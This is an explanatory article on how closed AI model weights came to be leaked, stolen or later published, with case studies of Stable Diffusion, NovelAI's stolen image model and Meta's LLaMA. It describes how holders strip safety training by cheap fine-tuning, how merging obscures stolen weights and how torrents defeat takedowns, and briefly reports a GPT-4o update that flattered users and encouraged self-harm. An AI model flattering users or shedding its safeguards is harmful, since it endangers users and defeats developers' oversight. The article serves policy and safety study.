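# Leaks and later open releases of AI model weights first deployed as closed

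## What a closed release is and how it ends

A trained AI model, such as those behind ChatGPT, consists mostly of a large file of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights repeatedly against examples, and afterwards they largely determine what the model produces from a given input. In a closed release, the public does not get this file. The developer either lets people use the model through a website or programming interface, on computers that it or a partner runs, or gives access only to users it has approved. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, even if the licence restricts their use.

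Since 2019, several models first released as closed have later had their weights made public. In some cases someone leaked the weights, and in others the developer published them weeks or years after launch. Anyone who considers closed models safer is relying on them to stay closed, so it matters how long they do in practice.

### What a holder of the weights can do

A weight file is information that people can inspect, copy and pass on. On a suitable computer, it is also a tool that can draft an essay or sort social media posts. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) uses this distinction to propose a safer form of deployment, called structured access, in which the developer lets people use the tool but keeps the information.

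Developers usually provide closed access through an application programming interface (API). A customer's program sends a request over the internet, the model runs on the developer's or a partner's servers, and only the answer comes back. Shevlane gives the early example of GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI offered to approved users, with safety standards for anyone who built an application on it. An API lets the developer monitor use, cut off customers who break the rules, and withdraw an ability that turns out to be harmful.

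None of this works on someone who has the file. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes what changes. The holder runs the model on their own choice of hardware, so the developer cannot see what they do with it. Many safeguards are separate programs that screen requests and answers, and the holder can leave them switched off. With a little work, the holder can also remove the model's learned tendency to refuse harmful requests by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller set of data to change its behaviour. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites an experiment in which Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, a chat model from Meta, for less than $200 of computing. The holder can then copy the file, altered or not, for anyone else.

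The contrast between closed and open weights is not clear-cut. Some developers let API customers fine-tune a model without seeing its weights, and Zhan and colleagues removed a closed model's protections that way. The developer can, however, monitor this fine-tuning and stop offering it. People who have a model's weights may also be unable to use them. *Beyond Release* (2025) distinguishes a model's release from access to it, which depends partly on whether people have the resources to run it. Someone with an ordinary laptop cannot run the largest models, although they may be able to rent hardware that can.

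Most reasons for wanting a model's weights are ordinary. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science with contributors from more than 30 countries, Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026) note that open weights let researchers test a model independently, let smaller groups adapt it to neglected languages, and let users keep sensitive data on their own machines. The same freedoms also help people who want to remove the model's safeguards.

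### From internal use to open weights

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of openness, based on systems that developers announced between 2018 and 2022: fully closed, staged release, hosted access, API access, downloadable, and fully open. "Fully open" requires the training data and other components as well as the weights, which is why most open-weight models are not open source in the strict sense. In this scheme, a developer separately chooses whether to give everyone or only selected people access to a hosted or downloadable model.

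For the question of who holds the weights, a shorter list is enough.

| Form of release | Who has the weight file | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use | The developer | Anything, including deleting the model |
| Hosted application | The developer, sometimes a hosting partner | Monitor use, change the model, withdraw it |
| API | The developer, sometimes a hosting partner | The same, and vet those who build on the model |
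| Gated release | Approved outsiders as well | Enforce the terms of access, if it learns of a breach |
| Open weights | Anyone | Publish a corrected version and hope that users adopt it |

Hosted applications, APIs and gated releases are all closed releases because the public cannot download the weights, but they carry quite different risks. In a gated release, as with Meta's LLaMA in 2023, approved outsiders receive the files themselves, and the developer has to trust every one of them. Solaiman calls gating of downloadable systems "unreliable as a technical mechanism", because researchers share things within their own circles and the developer cannot check whether a recipient has passed on the weights. Solaiman still sees some use in gating because it creates a barrier. Shevlane makes the more basic objection that once people have received a piece of information, the giver cannot take it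 back after learning more about its dangers.

Solaiman placed each system on the gradient by its original form of release, though systems can later move along it. OpenAI's GPT-2, for example, is listed under "staged", but Solaiman noted that it might by then count as downloadable.

### How large the file is

The size of a weight file follows from two numbers. One is the count of parameters, the individual numbers that make up the model. The other is how many bits of computer storage each of them takes. *LLM Memory Calculator* gives the formula, in which the division by eight converts bits to bytes:

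size in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

*How Much Memory Does Llama-3 70B Actually Need?* (2026) applies this to a Meta model with 70 billion parameters. The weights take up 140 GB at 16 bits each, a common precision for release, and 35 GB at 4 bits.

Going from 16 bits to 4 is an example of quantisation, which *Optimizing AI Inference Across the Deployment Stack* (Singh, Pflueger and colleagues, 2026) defines as replacing a model's numbers with lower-precision versions. Quantised files are slightly larger than the formula predicts because they also store the scaling factors needed to convert the numbers back to their original range. The loss of quality is usually small, but it depends on the model and the method. *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026) reports a test in which the accuracy of Llama-3.1-70B fell from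 95.3% to 92.1% at 4 bits and to 65.1% at 8 bits. One would expect a smaller loss at 8 bits than at 4, so a bad conversion can do more damage than using fewer bits.

These files are small enough to copy easily. Over a home connection of 100 megabits per second, 35 GB takes about 47 minutes to transfer and 140 GB a little over three hours. Either fits on a cheap portable drive. Bengio and colleagues estimate that developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and a person who copies the model pays none of that. The copy works as well as the original, and the owner may not notice the copying because the original stays where it was. After one copy leaks, everyone else can download it from the person who has it.

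### Why nobody can take weights back

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. Casper and colleagues use the episode to show what a developer loses by publishing weights, and *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes open-weight models as having "no undo button". The developer can stop offering a file or offer a better one, but it has no reliable way to stop people using and sharing the copies they already have.

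According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, removing model weights from the main hosting sites is a significant barrier to casual misusers, who may not know where else to look. It does little to stop a determined person if anyone has stored the file or uploaded it elsewhere.

By 2026 several groups had set out to make sure that somebody always has a copy of a model's weights. They use BitTorrent, which lets people who hold a file send pieces of it directly to one another, so no central host has to store it. *LibreAGI* (Park, 2026) examines one such archive, a members-only site of the same name. On 30 November 2026 its catalogue had 33 entries, about 936 GB in all, and 23 of them were open models that someone had altered to remove their refusals. Members earn credit for keeping files available, at four times the basic rate when theirs is the only copy left. The site also publishes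 a signed catalogue with the technical description of every torrent. If the site closed, an outsider could use those descriptions to reconnect the people who still hold the files.

Pirate Face's *Turn AI into torrents that live forever* advertises the same service on a larger scale, with more than 669,000 models eligible for copying from Hugging Face, the main public host for model files. *LibreAGI, el arca de Noé de los modelos de inteligencia artificial* (Alvy, 2026) names two more archives, LLM Torrents and DrForbin.

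These sites have so far done less than they advertise. "Eligible" does not mean that anyone holds a copy. Pirate Face's front page listed DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a 765 GB model, with only one participant sharing it. llama.garden, another listing site, has a button for reporting that nobody is sharing a file any more. Park found that all 30 of the original pages behind LibreAGI's catalogue were still up on Hugging Face, so nobody had yet needed the archive. Copies can disappear when people stop sharing them, especially if the models are large and unpopular, but no developer or government can count on being able to eliminate them. LibreAGI and Pirate Face take only models that are already public on Hugging Face, so they are not collections of leaked files, but the technique works on any file.

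### The closed period

A model's closed period runs from its first closed release to the day the public can download its weights. Internal use before that release does not count. A quantised copy also ends the period, since people can run and alter it as they can the full file.

A leak, meaning publication without the developer's permission, can end the closed period in two ways. Someone entitled to hold the weights, such as an approved researcher or a business customer who runs the model on its own servers, may pass them on. Or an intruder may break into a computer, steal the weights and publish them. Preventing both kinds of leak requires careful vetting of customers as well as good security at the developer.

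Theft alone does not end the closed period. A government or rival company that stole a model would have good reason to keep the theft secret, and the model would still appear closed to everyone else. Closed periods therefore measure how long the public lacked the weights, which may be longer than the developer had sole control of them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that there was no known theft of model weights that had been confirmed and publicly documented as of December 2025. This is hard to reconcile with the 2022 intrusion at NovelAI, an image-generation service, unless the report uses a narrower definition of theft. Either way, it is weak evidence about undiscovered thefts.

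The last way the closed period can end is a later open release, in which the developer publishes the weights of a model it first offered as closed. The weights can't be recalled afterward, just as after a leak, but the developer chooses when to release them. It can first test what happens when someone fine-tunes the model for harm, and it can decide not to publish. After a leak, outsiders have a model whose safeguards the developer may have designed on the assumption that the weights would never leave its servers.

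A closed release does not end when another developer or the same company releases an open model that is about as capable, though people often confuse the two events. When OpenAI published the gpt-oss models in August 2025, for instance, the weights of the models behind ChatGPT stayed private. A competitor can get close to a closed model's abilities without its weights, by building a good model independently or by distillation, which is training one model on the outputs of another. This now happens fairly quickly. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put the open model Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed frontier on 3 December 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports an average gap of about four months on an index that combines many benchmarks, and Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, finds a longer gap for computer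 security tasks. These figures measure how long a closed model's level of ability stays exclusive, not how long its weights stay private. Someone who wants to study the exact model that a company still serves to customers, perhaps to find attacks that will work on it, gains much more from that model's weights than from a rival with similar scores.

A regulator who asks less of a developer because its model is closed has to care about both durations. The lighter treatment rests on the developer's ability to monitor use and withdraw the model, which ends when the weights become public, even though the model remains in use. If the closed period lasts a month, then given the gaps above, a frontier model's weights would probably become public before any open model had caught up, and a safety assessment that covered only the API version would already be out of date. If the period lasts three years,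 open models will very likely have overtaken the old one, and publishing it should add little risk. Much of the policy debate instead treats open and closed as fixed categories. Bengio and colleagues describe a dispute over whether open-weight models should face special requirements or enjoy exemptions, and the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration concluded in 2024, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* recounts, that the evidence did not yet justify restricting them. Neither addresses what should be required of a developer whose model is closed when the regulator looks at it and open some months later.

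## Two image models in 2022: Stable Diffusion and NovelAI

In 2022 the weights of two image generators became public before their developers intended. Stable Diffusion, which turns a written description into a picture, leaked after its developers had shared it with about a thousand researchers. An intruder stole NovelAI's image model, a fine-tuned version of Stable Diffusion that the company had not shared with anyone.

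### Stable Diffusion: from researchers to the public in twelve days

The London startup Stability AI developed Stable Diffusion with the company Runway and CompVis, a research group at LMU Munich. In its *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement* of August 2022, Stability AI opened what it called the first stage of the release, for researchers only, and promised a public release "soon". Hugging Face hosted the weights for approved users. ActuIA, a French AI news site, reports that this stage began on 10 August with about 1,000 researchers. The model needed less than 10 GB of graphics memory, so anyone who obtained the file could run it on a good gaming computer.

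CompVis' *README from CompViz/stable-diffusion* gives the purpose of this gated release as preventing "misuse and harm", and the research licence forbade recipients to pass the weights on without the developers' consent. Somebody shared them without consent within days. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 314* records a reported leak on the forum 4chan, where users made pornographic fakes of celebrities. The entry gives the date as 17 August but relies on a single news article, so the exact day is uncertain. Stability's chief executive, Emad Mostaque, confirmed the leak that October in a session that the developer Bryce Drennan transcribed as imaginAIry's *Q&A with Emad Mostaque*. He said that the weights leaked when the company released them "for academia", but did not say who was responsible.

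With so many recipients, a leak was likely. If each of 1,000 people independently has a 1-in-1,000 chance of passing on the file, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. If each has a 1-in-200 chance, it rises to over 99%.

The public release followed on 22 August, so the leak made the model publicly available about five days early. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* recommends version 1.4, while the researchers had received version 1.3. The difference was small, since both versions started from the same checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) and were then trained for 225,000 more steps for version 1.4 and 195,000 for version 1.3, according to the notes accompanying Esser's *Release under CreativeML Open RAIL M License* (2022).

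The public version also came with a licence that banned certain uses, a filter for explicit images, and an invisible watermark identifying pictures as machine-made. The people on 4chan had the weights without any of these. Users of the public version could turn the filter off, so from 22 August anyone could use the official download to make fake celebrity pornography. The developers also put the older research checkpoints under the new licence, so within a week the leaked version was legal to download.

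The leak may have sped up the public release, though there is no direct evidence that it did. On 18 August, ETCentric's *Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion Text-to-Image Generator* (2022) still put the public release in "the coming weeks", but it came four days later. However, Stability had announced before the leak that it planned to release the model publicly, and it never gave a date.

Counting from 10 August, Stable Diffusion was closed for about seven days, and would have been closed for twelve without the leak. The closed period was actually somewhat longer, because more than 10,000 people had tested a hosted version on Discord before then.

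In October, Mostaque said the developers of the next version, Stable Diffusion 1.5, wanted more time because of "edge cases of danger". Runway then published the weights. Stability called the publication a leak of its intellectual property and asked Hugging Face to remove the weights, but soon withdrew the request, as julien-c reported on Hugging Face's behalf in *Legal issue(s)*. Two of the model's developers therefore disagreed about whether this was a leak. When several organisations build a model together, the one most willing to release it may determine when the weights become public.

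### The theft from NovelAI

NovelAI is a subscription service for writing stories with AI, run by the American company Anlatan. On 3 October 2022, six weeks after the open release of Stable Diffusion, it launched an image generator that specialised in anime. According to Nieman Lab, demand was so heavy that the company had to pause the service for emergency maintenance. To make the generator, Anlatan had trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 further on anime pictures, which Stable Diffusion's licence allowed. Anlatan kept the new model closed, which the licence also allowed as long as users remained bound by the same use restrictions.

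On 6 October an intruder got into Anlatan's repositories and took source code and model weights. By 10 October Mostaque was publicly answering questions about the theft and refusing to support "any leaked models" in Stability's Discord community. NovelAI's image model therefore stayed closed for between three days and about a week.

After the leak, Anlatan sent websites copyright notices describing what had been taken. GitHub (2022), the main site for hosting code, published one dated 30 November. In it, Anlatan declared under penalty of perjury that a user was distributing "our model and development code" for the second time. The code included "hydra", part of the software that ran the service. Anlatan stated that the original was in a private repository that the user had no permission to access.

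LibreSD, in *NovelAI*, a later re-upload to Hugging Face, gives an idea of the weight files. Four of them come to about 22 GB.

| File | Size | What the size suggests |
|---|---|---|
| animefull-latest | 7.7 GB | 32 bits per weight, with a second copy of the image network |
| animefull-prevgood | 7.7 GB | The same |
| animefull-final-pruned | 4.27 GB | 32 bits per weight, one copy |
| animesfw-final-pruned | 2.13 GB | 16 bits per weight, one copy |

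The design of Stable Diffusion explains the last column. Its main image network has 860 million parameters and the part that reads the text has 123 million. At 32 bits per parameter, the two take up 3.9 GB, and a smaller component that converts the result into pixels brings the total to 4.27 GB. The largest files are 3.4 GB bigger, the size of a second copy of the image network. Developers often keep two copies during training, the current weights and a running average of them. The intruder therefore seems to have taken working files from Anlatan's training runs as well as compact versions suitable for serving to customers. "Full" in the names refers to the full set of training pictures, and "sfw" presumably to a version trained only on pictures that were safe for work.

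The NovelAI theft is the clearest case of weights stolen from a company that had given them to nobody. With Stable Diffusion, as with Meta's LLaMA in 2023, outsiders held the files legitimately and any of them could share a copy. NovelAI's customers never had the weights, so vetting them better would have made no difference. Only the company's security protected the weights, and the theft came in the first week of sales, when staff were also struggling to keep the service running.

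Mostaque believed that NovelAI had been about to open-source its improvements, perhaps the following week. If so, the plan probably covered methods and code. Within days of the breach, NovelAI published an account of how it had changed Stable Diffusion. For example, it explained that cropping every training picture to a square could remove a monarch's head but leave "crown" in the label, which taught the model a wrong association. A competitor could learn from this account but would still have had to train a model, unlike someone with the stolen weights.

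### How merging hid the origin of the files

Users soon began to build on the stolen model. Some fine-tuned it on more pictures. Others merged it with other models, which is quicker because it involves no training and no training data. Models descended from Stable Diffusion 1.x have the same structure, so each weight in one has a counterpart in the others, and a short program can combine them. The simplest method is a weighted average:

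new weight = (1 − a) × weight in A + a × weight in B

With a = 0.3, the result is 70% model A and 30% model B. A second method, called "add difference", uses three models:

new weight = weight in A + m × (weight in B − weight in C)

If B is a fine-tuned version of C, the part in brackets is what the fine-tuning changed. Adding it to A gives A some of what B learned.

*aichan pick*, a collection of models from a Korean forum, includes the recipe for one called Treebark. Its maker started with Anything V3, a popular anime model, then subtracted NovelAI's stolen "sfw" checkpoint from its stolen "full" checkpoint and added 0.2 times the result. Next, the maker subtracted NovelAI's stolen model from another user's model and added the whole difference. The maker then blended in a model called BasilMix, in a different proportion for each layer of the network, and finally added 0.2 times the difference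 between yet another model and Stable Diffusion 1.5.

Treebark is easy to trace because its maker named the models merged into it. The same collection includes LamentMix, whose listed base is AOM3, another community model. To trace LamentMix further back, a reader has to find the recipe for AOM3 and then the recipes for the models merged into it, if anyone wrote them down. Someone can upload a merged model without knowing that it was made with stolen weights.

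Technical checks can't always show whether a model was made from NovelAI's. Websites can recognise an exact copy of a file by its digital fingerprint, but any merge changes the fingerprint completely. An investigator could also subtract Stable Diffusion 1.4's weights from those of NovelAI's model and a suspect model, then check whether the differences are similar. This should work well on a first-generation merge, but each equal merge with an unrelated model halves NovelAI's contribution, leaving about 3% after five merges. There is also no obvious percentage below which a model stops being a copy. Stable Diffusion's licence counts anything made from the model's weights as a derivative, whatever the share, but people who took NovelAI's files had not agreed to any licence from Anlatan.

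Aituts, a site with guides to image generators, describes Anything V3 as a fine-tuned version of the leaked model and an ingredient of every major anime model of the time. "Every" is hard to verify, and the site dates the leak a month late, but the leaked model evidently had wide influence. In *anything-v3.0 DMCA*, a discussion on Hugging Face, one user claimed that Anything V3 infringed Anlatan's copyright and quoted two notices that the company had sent to Google on 12 November 2022. Other users dismissed this as spam. The notices concerned online notebooks that people were using to distribute the leaked checkpoints themselves, not Anything V3. In *商用利用不可能 no commercial use*, another user, ryuuusyutumodelleaked, cited the same notices against a different popular merge, and the merge's owner closed the thread. Neither discussion established where the disputed model had come from.

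Anlatan's notices to Google and GitHub targeted direct distribution, and even that took a lot of work. The GitHub notice listed 23 copies that other users had made of the offending repository, because the site requires a complainant to identify each one separately. The repository mostly contained links to the leaked software, so taking it down did not remove the weights themselves. In one notice to Google, Anlatan complained that the form would not accept the address of the offending notebook. In 2024 Hugging Face still hosted *animefull latest*, a converted copy that its uploader openly called leaked and that had been downloaded 64 times in the previous month. Even if Anlatan had found every such copy, it would still have had to pursue the merged models one uploader at a time and prove that each was derived from the leaked weights.

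### NovelAI's own release in 2024

Anlatan published the files for NovelAI's *nai-anime-v1-full* on Hugging Face on 20 August 2024, 687 days after the image generator's launch. On the accompanying page, NovelAI describes this as its oldest anime model, trained on the full dataset, and offers the weights for research and personal use. Both the CreativeML Open RAIL-M licence, inherited from Stable Diffusion, and the Creative Commons licence CC BY-NC-SA 4.0 apply. The Creative Commons licence forbids commercial use and requires people who share altered versions to use the same terms. The download does not include the text-reading component, which users can copy from Stable Diffusion 1.4.

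By then the model had little commercial value. *NovelAI Diffusion V3*, a user's guide, identifies the leaked model as version 1, and NovelAI had released version 3 in November 2023. The company may have planned to open its old models all along, or it may have seen no point in guarding one that had already leaked. It later opened version 2 on similar terms, although that version had not leaked in 2022, which suggests that the leak was not the only reason for the releases.

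The official release gave people a lawful copy for non-commercial use. The legal position of anyone selling pictures or services made with a merged model remained unclear, because the model might contain stolen weights and the seller might have no way of knowing.

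## Meta's LLaMA, 2023: a leak from approved researchers

In February 2023 Meta began giving approved researchers the weights of LLaMA, a family of language models. A week later the weights leaked, and anyone could download them. Stable Diffusion had also leaked during a gated release six months earlier, but that leak only brought forward by a few days a public release that Stability AI had already promised. Meta had announced no plan to release LLaMA's weights to the public.

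### The release and the approval process

Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), published on 24 February, lists models with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters and a licence that allowed only non-commercial research. Academics, industry laboratories and people in government or civil society could apply for the weights, and Meta would decide case by case. Meta said the limits were partly to prevent misuse.

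LLaMA was unusually capable for its size because its developers had trained fairly small models on much more text than was typical. *LLaMA* (2023), the paper that came with the release, reports that the 13-billion-parameter version beat OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on most benchmarks. The smaller model could run on a single graphics processor (GPU), so an individual who got hold of the file could use it.

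In November 2022, Meta released Galactica, a language model for scientific writing, and shut it down after three days of criticism, partly because it cited nonexistent research papers. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, gave that reaction as the reason for restricting LLaMA, as Goldman recounts in *How Mark Zuckerberg has fully rebuilt Meta around Llama* (2024). According to The New York Times (2023), Meta's researchers had wanted to release LLaMA openly, but the legal and policy teams feared the company would be blamed for misuse. Releasing it only to researchers looks like a compromise between the two groups.

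The evidence on how carefully Meta vetted applicants is thin. The New York Times reports that Meta gave LLaMA to 4,000 outside researchers and soon had more than 100,000 requests, but it is not clear how many of those requests Meta approved. The Decoder's *Meta's LLaMA leak* mentions numerous Reddit comments saying that Meta gave access without asking much, but these are hearsay.

Shawn Presser, an independent AI researcher, described LLaMA's download system in an interview transcript published under the username shawwn (2023). By Presser's account, Meta sent each approved applicant a download link, and the person who leaked LLaMA accidentally included theirs among the leaked files. Presser tried the link and it worked. Meta's servers evidently did not check who was using a link, so anyone who obtained one could download the weights, however strictly Meta had vetted applicants.

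So many people received the file that a leak would have been likely even with a better system. If each of 4,000 people independently has a 1-in-1,000 chance of passing it on, the chance that at least one does is 98%. Under the same assumption, the chance for Stable Diffusion's 1,000 recipients is 63%.

### The leak, day by day

A user called "llamanon" posted the torrent on 4chan, in a thread about role-playing with chatbots. The Verge's *Meta’s powerful AI language model has leaked online* dates the post to 3 March, seven days after the release. Analytics India Magazine's *Meta’s LLaMA Leaked to the Public, Thanks To 4chan* dates it to the evening of Thursday 2 March, India time. LLaMA was therefore closed for six or seven days.

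The torrent probably held all four models, although the magazine mentions only the smallest and largest. shawwn (2023) estimated in the notes to a download script that the torrent would take about six hours to download at 11 megabytes per second, which comes to 238 GB. The four models together take up 236 GB at 16 bits per weight.

Someone also opened a pull request, a proposed change that a repository's owners can accept or refuse, on Meta's LLaMA repository on GitHub. It would have added the torrent link to Meta's official instructions, supposedly to save the company bandwidth. iiab.live's *LLaMA*, a copy of a Wikipedia article from May 2023, dates the request to the day of the leak. Analytics India Magazine read it as a dig at the application process. Meta had not responded by 25 March. A second pull request, on 4 March, offered links to copies of the weights on Hugging Face.

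At about the same time, Presser found the leaker's download link and published a script called llama-dl so that others could use it. The link was almost 20 times as fast as the torrent. Meta disabled the link within about two hours. Ninety minutes later, Presser had copied everything to a Cloudflare storage service, and the script worked again.

On 6 March Meta asked Hugging Face to remove the repositories holding the weights, and Hugging Face complied. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, warned users not to upload LLaMA, as Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* reports. Meta did not deny the leak when Vice asked. In its statement, Meta acknowledged that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process" but defended the release strategy as a balance between responsibility and openness. Meta also said it would keep sharing LLaMA with approved researchers,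 according to Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*.

Meta refused to tell The Verge whether the leaked files were genuine or where they had come from. Matthew Di Ferrante, a machine learning engineer, compared them with an official copy and found they matched. This suggests that Meta had not marked each recipient's weights, and that it could trace the leaker only because of the forgotten link. Presser expected Meta to look up the link in its records, but it is unclear whether Meta did.

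On 20 March, a contractor acting for Meta sent GitHub a copyright notice about llama-dl (Meta, 2023, preserved in a copy of GitHub's public record). The next day, GitHub applied the notice to the script and every repository copied from it, 403 in all. Anlatan had listed 23 copies individually in its notice about the NovelAI leak. Meta did not have to list each copy, because GitHub will act against a whole network of more than 100 repositories if the complainant alleges that most of them infringe.

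### Why the takedowns did not end circulation

Meta closed its own link quickly but took longer to deal with other people's copies. Its notice about llama-dl came 17 days after the torrent. By 6 March, more than 140,000 people had already seen Presser's post announcing the new copy, and Presser assumed that thousands had downloaded the weights.

That notice did not remove the weights either. The repository held a short script that downloaded them from elsewhere, so GitHub removed 403 copies of the download instructions but no copies of the weights. The instructions also survived, because a copy of the llama-dl notes is still on an independent code-hosting site. Presser had written in them that "The torrent isn't going anywhere". BitTorrent needs no central host, so Meta had no single site to send a notice to.

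Cheap hosting also helped. Storage companies usually charge for each gigabyte downloaded, which can make a popular model expensive to give away, but Cloudflare's service charged nothing for downloads. Distribution costs had been an obstacle when Presser's group tried to share a version of GPT-2 for an earlier project.

Meta could not use its copyright in LLaMA to stop people from writing software to run the model. The best-known program, llama.cpp, did not include the weights. In April, Justine (2023), a contributor to the project, told new users to request access from Meta, but the program worked equally well with leaked files.

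The takedowns and the licence probably restrained businesses, which had more to lose than hobbyists. According to The Decoder's *Meta is a leader in open-source AI*, Zuckerberg said in June 2023 that people widely respected the ban on commercial use. Meta had an interest in saying so, but a company selling a product based on stolen weights would have been easy to sue.

### Local versions and Alpaca

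At first even the smallest LLaMA model needed close to 30 GB of GPU memory, according to Analytics India Magazine. That is more than most gaming computers have. Users got around this by quantisation, storing each weight with fewer bits. The formula given earlier shows how much it saves:

| Model | 16 bits per weight | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 14 GB | 7 GB | 3.5 GB |
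| 13 billion | 26 GB | 13 GB | 6.5 GB |
| 33 billion | 66 GB | 33 GB | 16.5 GB |
| 65 billion | 130 GB | 65 GB | 32.5 GB |

Within days of the leak, people were running a LLaMA model on a single Nvidia RTX 3060, a mid-range gaming card. Another user ran the 7-billion-parameter version on an ordinary desktop processor, at several words a second. The largest model, at 8 bits, fitted on one data-centre GPU with 80 GB of memory. A user quoted in Presser's notes was renting one for $1.50 an hour. The programmer Simon Willison got the 13-billion-parameter version working on a MacBook Pro, according to *Runaway LLaMA*. By 14 March somebody had LLaMA running on a Pixel 5, an older phone, at about one second per token (a word or piece of a word), as Willison noted in *Stanford Alpaca, and the acceleration of on-device large language model development*.

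Outsiders also found that Meta's sample code made the model look worse than it was. Many early users were unimpressed, and Presser traced the problem to the settings that control how the program picks each next word. They allowed too much randomness and had no penalty for repetition, so the model kept repeating itself. After changing them, Presser judged LLaMA to be close to GPT-3. This was one person's impression, based largely on questions about *Star Trek*, but it shows that users could improve the results without changing the weights.

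LLaMA was a base model, so it could continue a piece of text but had not been trained to follow instructions. On 6 March Presser guessed that a research group might turn it into something like ChatGPT within a year or so. A week later, a Stanford team published work that partly achieved this.

In *Alpaca*, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA to follow instructions. They started with 175 human-written examples, each an instruction with a response, and used OpenAI's closed model text-davinci-003 to generate more in the same style until they had 52,000. This cost less than $500 in API fees. Training LLaMA on the examples took three hours on eight rented GPUs and cost less than $100. In a blind comparison, judges preferred Alpaca's answer 90 times and text-davinci-003's 89 times.

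The near tie is weaker evidence than it looks, because the judges were five of the student authors and 179 comparisons leave a margin of error of about seven percentage points either way. The test also used everyday requests, such as emails and social media posts, so it reveals little about harder work. Alpaca's answers tended to be short, and it made basic mistakes, such as naming Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania. But it was clearly cheap to make, because Meta had already paid for the expensive training of the base model and OpenAI's model had supplied the examples of good behaviour.

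VentureBeat points out that Stanford had Meta's approval to use LLaMA, so Alpaca did not depend on the leak. The team held back the fine-tuned weights while it asked Meta for guidance, but it published the 52,000 examples and the training recipe, so anyone with the leaked weights could make a similar model for $100 of computing. Stanford's public demonstration had a content filter and a watermark, though Stanford acknowledged that people who trained their own version could avoid both. It later took the demonstration down, citing hosting costs and the filter's inadequacies.

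By June 2023, LLaMA was the basis of several other chatbots, including Vicuna and OpenAssistant. In April, the company Together had started RedPajama, an attempt to recreate LLaMA's training data, and released about 1.2 trillion tokens of text. Developers could use this text to train a similar model without Meta's weights or licence.

### The dispute over harm

After the leak, the cybersecurity researcher Jeffrey Ladish predicted "loads of personalized spam and phishing attempts" and called open-sourcing such models a terrible idea. His prediction was plausible because a model that writes fluent text can adapt a fraudulent message to each victim at almost no cost, and no provider can cut off a scammer who runs the model at home.

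Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who study AI's effects on society, were sceptical. They wrote that people had been predicting a wave of malicious use for some time, but that there seemed to be no documented cases. They excluded students cheating with ChatGPT and websites full of machine-written spam, because they did not think these were intended to cause harm. A broader definition would have included more cases, and in March 2023 ChatGPT was only three months old. Still, their argument put the burden on critics to show that lack of access to a model had been holding scammers back.

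Presser thought it was not, arguing that using a language model for evil takes talent, dedication and time, which bad actors tend to lack. Presser estimated, without offering a calculation, that the benefits would outweigh the harms by at least ten to one, and recalled that people had once called the full version of GPT-2 dangerous too. Presser did foresee one serious abuse, automated phone calls that trick elderly people into revealing their bank details. Within two weeks, running LLaMA took less expertise and money than Presser had assumed.

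Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, was concerned less with LLaMA's known abilities than with undiscovered ones. CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* reports Clark's argument that developers do not fully know what their models can do, so each widely distributed model gives someone another chance to discover a dangerous ability. That concern would apply to LLaMA's successors even if LLaMA itself proved harmless.

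Several people with different views on openness agreed that a leak was a bad way to achieve it. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, said that LLaMA was now in the worst position of all, still fairly closed to the general public but available to every malicious actor who looked for it. *Runaway LLaMA* favours open release but makes much the same complaint. It points out that Stanford's researchers withheld Alpaca's weights out of respect for Meta's rights, while people with bad intentions could use the torrent. Stella Biderman, who directs the non-profit AI laboratory EleutherAI, feared that companies would trust academics less and share less with them.

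Later events have not settled whether Ladish was right. In one early case, Alfredo Ortega, a software engineer and 4chan user, turned the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA into a chatbot on the messaging service Discord, and people got it to produce hate speech. Ortega said that the weights came from a legitimate download, in which case the leak made no difference. In June 2023, Siegel warned in *‘RedPilled AI’* that an extremist chatbot on 4chan could serve as a tool for radicalisation. Neither case establishes how many people the chatbots influenced.

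Goldman recounts a more serious case from November 2024, when Reuters reported that China's army had built AI applications for military use on an early version of Llama. The report is evidence that a foreign military used Meta's technology, but not that it needed the leak, since Meta had by then been offering Llama models to the public for over a year. The experiment described earlier, in which Lermen and colleagues cheaply removed the safety training from a Llama 2 model, shows that misuse is feasible but does not show that it is common.

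This evidence gives weak support to the prediction of widespread fraud, and no stronger support to the claim that the leak was safe. Meta cannot see what people do with a model on their own machines, and phishing emails are not labeled with the model that wrote them. Even if investigators identified the model as Llama, they would still have to find out where the criminal got the weights. Users had downloaded Llama models more than 600 million times by November 2024, so most copies in circulation probably did not come from the leak. The leak could have made a large difference only in the 137 days before Meta released Llama 2 openly, and nobody could measure misuse during that time.

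### The senators' letter

On 6 June 2023 two US senators, the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, who led the Senate subcommittee that covers privacy and technology, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. They asked nine questions and requested answers by 15 June. Hawley's office published the full letter in *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta, Warn of Misuse After ‘Leak’* (2023).

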